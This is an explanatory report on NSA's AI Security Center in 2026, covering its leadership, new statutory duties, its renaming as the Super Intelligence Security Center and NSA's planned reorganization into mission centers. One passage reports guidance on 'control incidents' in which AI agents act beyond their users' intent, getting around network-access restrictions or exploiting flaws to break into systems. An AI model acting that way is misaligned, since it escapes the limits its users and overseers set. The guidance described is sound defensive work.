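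Greg Smithberger, previously NSA's top official in the United Kingdom, was acting head of the directorate until he retired at the end of January 2026. David Imbordino, then the deputy chief, replaced him, also in an acting capacity. The Record's *NSA cyber directorate gets new acting leadership* cites three anonymous sources for this, and an NSA spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny it. Imbordino joined the agency shortly after the 11 September 2001 attacks. In 2020 he co-led a joint NSA and Cyber Command group that protected the presidential election from foreign interference.

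Gen. Joshua Rudd became head of both NSA and Cyber Command in March 2026. At the start of June, The Record's *NSA selects new leads for key cybersecurity posts* reported three permanent appointments. Imbordino would be Director of Cybersecurity, with Holly Baroody, a former top civilian at Cyber Command, as his deputy. Bruce Jones, who had spent his career in technical and operational jobs at NSA, would head the CCC.

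Nextgov/FCW's *NSA taps three officials for top cybersecurity positions* gave the same names. It cited two former officials for Imbordino's appointment but only one for the other two. NSA declined to comment to The Record. Imbordino's promotion is the best supported of the three, because by September he was speaking publicly as NSA's cybersecurity chief. Defense One reported that month that he hoped to use AI to sort intercepted data.

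Nobody appears to have reported whether Tahira Mammen, who became the center's chief in December 2023, still has the job, or who replaced her if she left. Neither Imbordino nor Jones seems to have commented publicly on the center.

Darren Turner, NSA's executive director, told a conference in May 2026 that the CCC and the center were at the forefront of the agency's work, The Record reported. He said 1,900 private organizations were working with the CCC, up from just over 1,000 in the autumn of 2024, but the report gives no figure for the center's own partners. Turner also said NSA was trying to understand how the various AI models could be used, and that any advantage from AI, defensive or offensive, "really starts with securing your networks". That is a reason to value the center, but the reported remarks include little detail about its work.

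### New duties in law, and one that went elsewhere

The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which became law on 18 December 2025, added a third function to the two that Congress had given the center a year earlier. Section 6601 requires the center to develop guidance to defend AI technologies from theft by "nation-state adversaries".

The text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), sets out what NSA's director must do in developing that guidance:

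- Identify vulnerabilities in advanced AI, with a focus on cybersecurity risks and on problems peculiar to protecting AI from theft or sabotage by a foreign state.
- Identify the parts of the AI supply chain or development process that would help such a state advance its own AI, or let it compromise American systems, if it got access to them.
- Identify strategies for detecting, resisting and recovering from such a state's attacks.

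The second task goes furthest beyond ordinary network defense because NSA has to work out which parts of an AI company's operation matter most to a rival. A trained model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, are an obvious example, since a state that copied them would have the model without paying to train it. Training methods might be another, and they are harder to protect because employees remember them.

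The section gives NSA wide discretion and sets no deadline. Outside organizations may help, but only voluntarily, and the director may lend them computing resources for work on model safety and security. The director must publish the guidance and may update it, but can do so "at unclassified or classified levels" and chooses who receives it. NSA could therefore comply with a classified document, and it does not appear to have identified any public document as this guidance.

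Lawfare correctly describes section 6601 as giving the job to the center. Congress put the guidance on the center's list of functions but addressed the detailed instructions to NSA's director. Some discussions of AI security in Congress in 2025 included calls for a "playbook", but the enacted section does not use that word.

The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the Senate intelligence committee reported on 20 May 2026, could give the center more duties. Section 704 is headed "Additional functions and requirements of Artificial Intelligence Security Center". Section 710 concerns the review of AI security flaws under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which the government decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use. The committee's reporting of the bill to the Senate gave the center no new powers.

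*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump issued on 2 June 2026, added classified testing of AI models' hacking ability to NSA's job but did not name the center. NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA before designating a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using this process to create a mandatory license for new models.

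Biden's 2024 memorandum had told NSA to do related work, including classified testing, through the center. Trump's order lets the director assign the testing to any part of the agency. The center would be a natural choice, since it already deals with frontier AI companies, but NSA has not said publicly that it chose the center.

### From "artificial" to "super"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed another order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name* that it directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "superintelligence" and "SI", but leaves legal definitions unchanged for now. The order covers official communications, websites, reports and policy documents, according to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026).

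The center's name changed between 8 and 20 October 2026, almost certainly because of the presidential order. The web menus on NSA's 1 October announcement about quantum-resistant encryption (NSA, 2026) and its 8 October release about Chinese hackers (NSA, 2026) still list the Artificial Intelligence Security Center. A 20 October press release (NSA, 2026) uses "Super Intelligence Security Center" in both the menu and the text.

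Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, and quotes Trump's explanation: "It's not artificial, it's super." Because "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, a reader who took the center's new name literally might think NSA had stopped worrying about ordinary AI systems and started preparing for something far more powerful.

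The center's web pages give it the same stated remit under both names, although the wording changed. Under the old name, NSA gave the center the goal of defending "the Nation's AI" through intelligence-informed collaboration with industry, universities and other government bodies. Under the new name, the page keeps the same three tenets and the same definition of AI security. The order did not amend any statute, so the center is still named the Artificial Intelligence Security Center in the law that requires it to exist.

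The center's publications did shift a little, however. The release of 20 October announced guidance on handling "SI control incidents", in which AI agents take significant real-world actions that their users did not intend. For example, an agent might get around restrictions on its network access, or find a flaw and use it to break into a system. The center issued the guidance with CISA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI center, and others.

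An attacker could cause such an incident, but so could an agent acting on its own. The center's earlier guidance dealt mostly with protecting AI from people, while this guidance is partly about protecting other systems from AI. That extends the idea of keeping a model from "doing the wrong thing" further than NSA's public explanations had. NSA still recommended the guidance especially to the center's usual audience, people defending national security systems and the defense industrial base.

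### Five mission centers

The reorganization could matter much more to the center than its new name. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reported on 13 September that NSA would replace its directorates with five mission centers, for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. Rudd had told the workforce earlier that month, starting a 30-day period for putting the plan into effect. The Washington Post first reported the plan.

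Nearly everything known about the plan comes from anonymous current and former officials. NSA did not respond to Matishak's request for comment. The list of five subjects is the best-supported part, because several news organizations reported it, although their sources may overlap. The timetable is also fairly consistent. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that implementation would probably begin in October. *Trump’s Spy Agency ‘Begging’ Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul* (Francis, 2026) relayed the Post's more detailed account, in which the new chiefs would submit plans by the end of September and the mission centers would start work in mid-October. Officials hoped that by January 2027 each mission center could do everything NSA needed from it.

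The plan gave less detail about existing units. Matishak's sources expected Tailored Access Operations, the agency's elite hacking group, to be placed under global intelligence. They did not know what would happen to the CCC, so they could not say where the AI Security Center would end up.

The simplest outcome would be for the CCC to move intact into the cybersecurity mission center. The AI Security Center would then stay in the CCC, and only the name of the organization above them would change. NSA could instead put the AI Security Center in the AI mission center, so that the people protecting AI models worked alongside those using and testing them. But that would depart from section 6504, the center's original statutory basis, which specifies the CCC. It would also go against Nakasone's view in 2023 that AI security is mainly a cybersecurity job. If NSA instead broke up the CCC, it would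 need either a new CCC of some kind or a change in the law.

An AI mission center built around intelligence work would probably also be more secretive than the CCC and harder for companies to deal with. Rudd could get around this by leaving the center's staff in the CCC's building regardless of the organization chart, but the reports do not say whether he considered that.

### The case for the plan, and the doubts

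The main argument for the reorganization is speed. Matishak's sources said Rudd wanted NSA's intelligence to reach military forces faster. Rudd had told senators at his January confirmation hearing that his "first priority is speed", followed by scale, innovation and integration. A mission center could help if it put everyone working on a subject such as China under one chief, so that urgent questions did not have to pass through several directorates.

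The reorganization could also create new boundaries. Chinese hackers trying to steal an American AI model would concern the China, cybersecurity and AI mission centers. The AI Security Center's job depends on getting intelligence about such hackers to the companies they are targeting, so it would need the chiefs of all three mission centers to cooperate.

Nakasone gave the idea qualified support at a security conference on 6 October. He said the world had changed so dramatically that it was "hard to imagine" NSA not changing (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*). He pointed to how little time defenders now have, saying "we're well past" the old rule of thumb that gave them an hour to act. When he took command in 2018, intruders typically needed hours to move from the first computer they compromised to others on the network. By 2025 the average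 was 29 minutes.

Nakasone's reservation was about execution. "I think it's how you implement the change," he said. He also worried about the government's national security workforce. By his figures, half the employees were over 50, only 10% were under 30, and 13.5% could retire immediately. His opinion carries some weight because he founded the center and knows how hard NSA is to change. He also sits on OpenAI's board, which gives him an interest in how the government deals with AI companies. Otto does not report any comment from him on where the center should go.

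NSA's last big reorganization gives some reason for doubt. In 2016 the agency began NSA21, which it described as a two-year plan. It merged the directorate that spied on foreign targets with the one that defended classified networks into a single Directorate of Operations, as South China Morning Post's *NSA plans major revamp, merging offensive and defensive wings* reported. The hope was that people who did both jobs together would be better at each.

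According to Matishak, current and former officials remain angry about NSA21 and consider it a failure that added bureaucratic confusion. A former official told the Post that the broader effort was still unfinished a decade later. NSA partly changed course in 2019, when it gave cybersecurity its own directorate again. If the mission centers go ahead, NSA will have reorganized its defensive work three times in about a decade.

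Rudd's plan may not repeat NSA21's problems, because NSA21 combined two kinds of work, whereas his plan would organize much of the agency by subject. His schedule is more worrying. NSA21 had two years and, according to that former official, did not finish. Rudd has allowed about four months, at an agency that had recently lost thousands of employees. Francis reports that a former official complained to the Post that NSA was "begging people to come back, especially leaders".

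A second precedent, EVO25, is less informative. NSA began this plan to consolidate its offices around the start of Trump's second term and later abandoned it. Matishak reports that many people saw it as a way to keep the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, from imposing its own plan. If they were right, EVO25 shows that NSA can announce a reorganization and not carry it out, but it doesn't show that a director who wanted one would fail.

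Rudd seems to have accepted the risk of mistakes. Current and former officials told Matishak that Rudd and Kosiba knew that moving so fast would "break things" and expected to adjust as they went. The Post's source was more critical, saying that the leadership did not know how it would do all this and would therefore "rush into reversible decisions". That approach may be sensible for moving desks and reporting lines, but it suits the CCC less well. A company that has lost its usual contact at NSA, or no longer knows who will see what it shares, may not come back when NSA reverses the decision.

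### Signs since October

The planned starting date has passed, but NSA does not appear to have said publicly whether the mission centers are operating. There is no sign on its website that the center has moved. In November 2026 the center's page still placed it in the CCC. The menu still listed the Super Intelligence Security Center under the CCC on the page for a 2 December joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director on how advances in AI affect encryption.

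The menu on NSA's website is weak evidence of how the agency is organized, because NSA could move people long before it edited a page. It is slightly better evidence than most such menus, since someone changed the center's name there in October without changing its position. But the menu has never shown which directorate the CCC belongs to, so it would look the same if a mission center had already replaced the Cybersecurity Directorate.

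The chief of the AI mission center also seems not to have been publicly identified. Matishak's sources said in September that NSA had chosen someone and might tell its staff as early as the next day. Francis, writing the same day from the Post's account, said it was unclear whether NSA had filled the five positions. The choice could indicate the center's purpose. A chief from signals intelligence would suggest a focus on using AI, while one from Imbordino's directorate might mean that NSA intends to bring AI security into the center as well.
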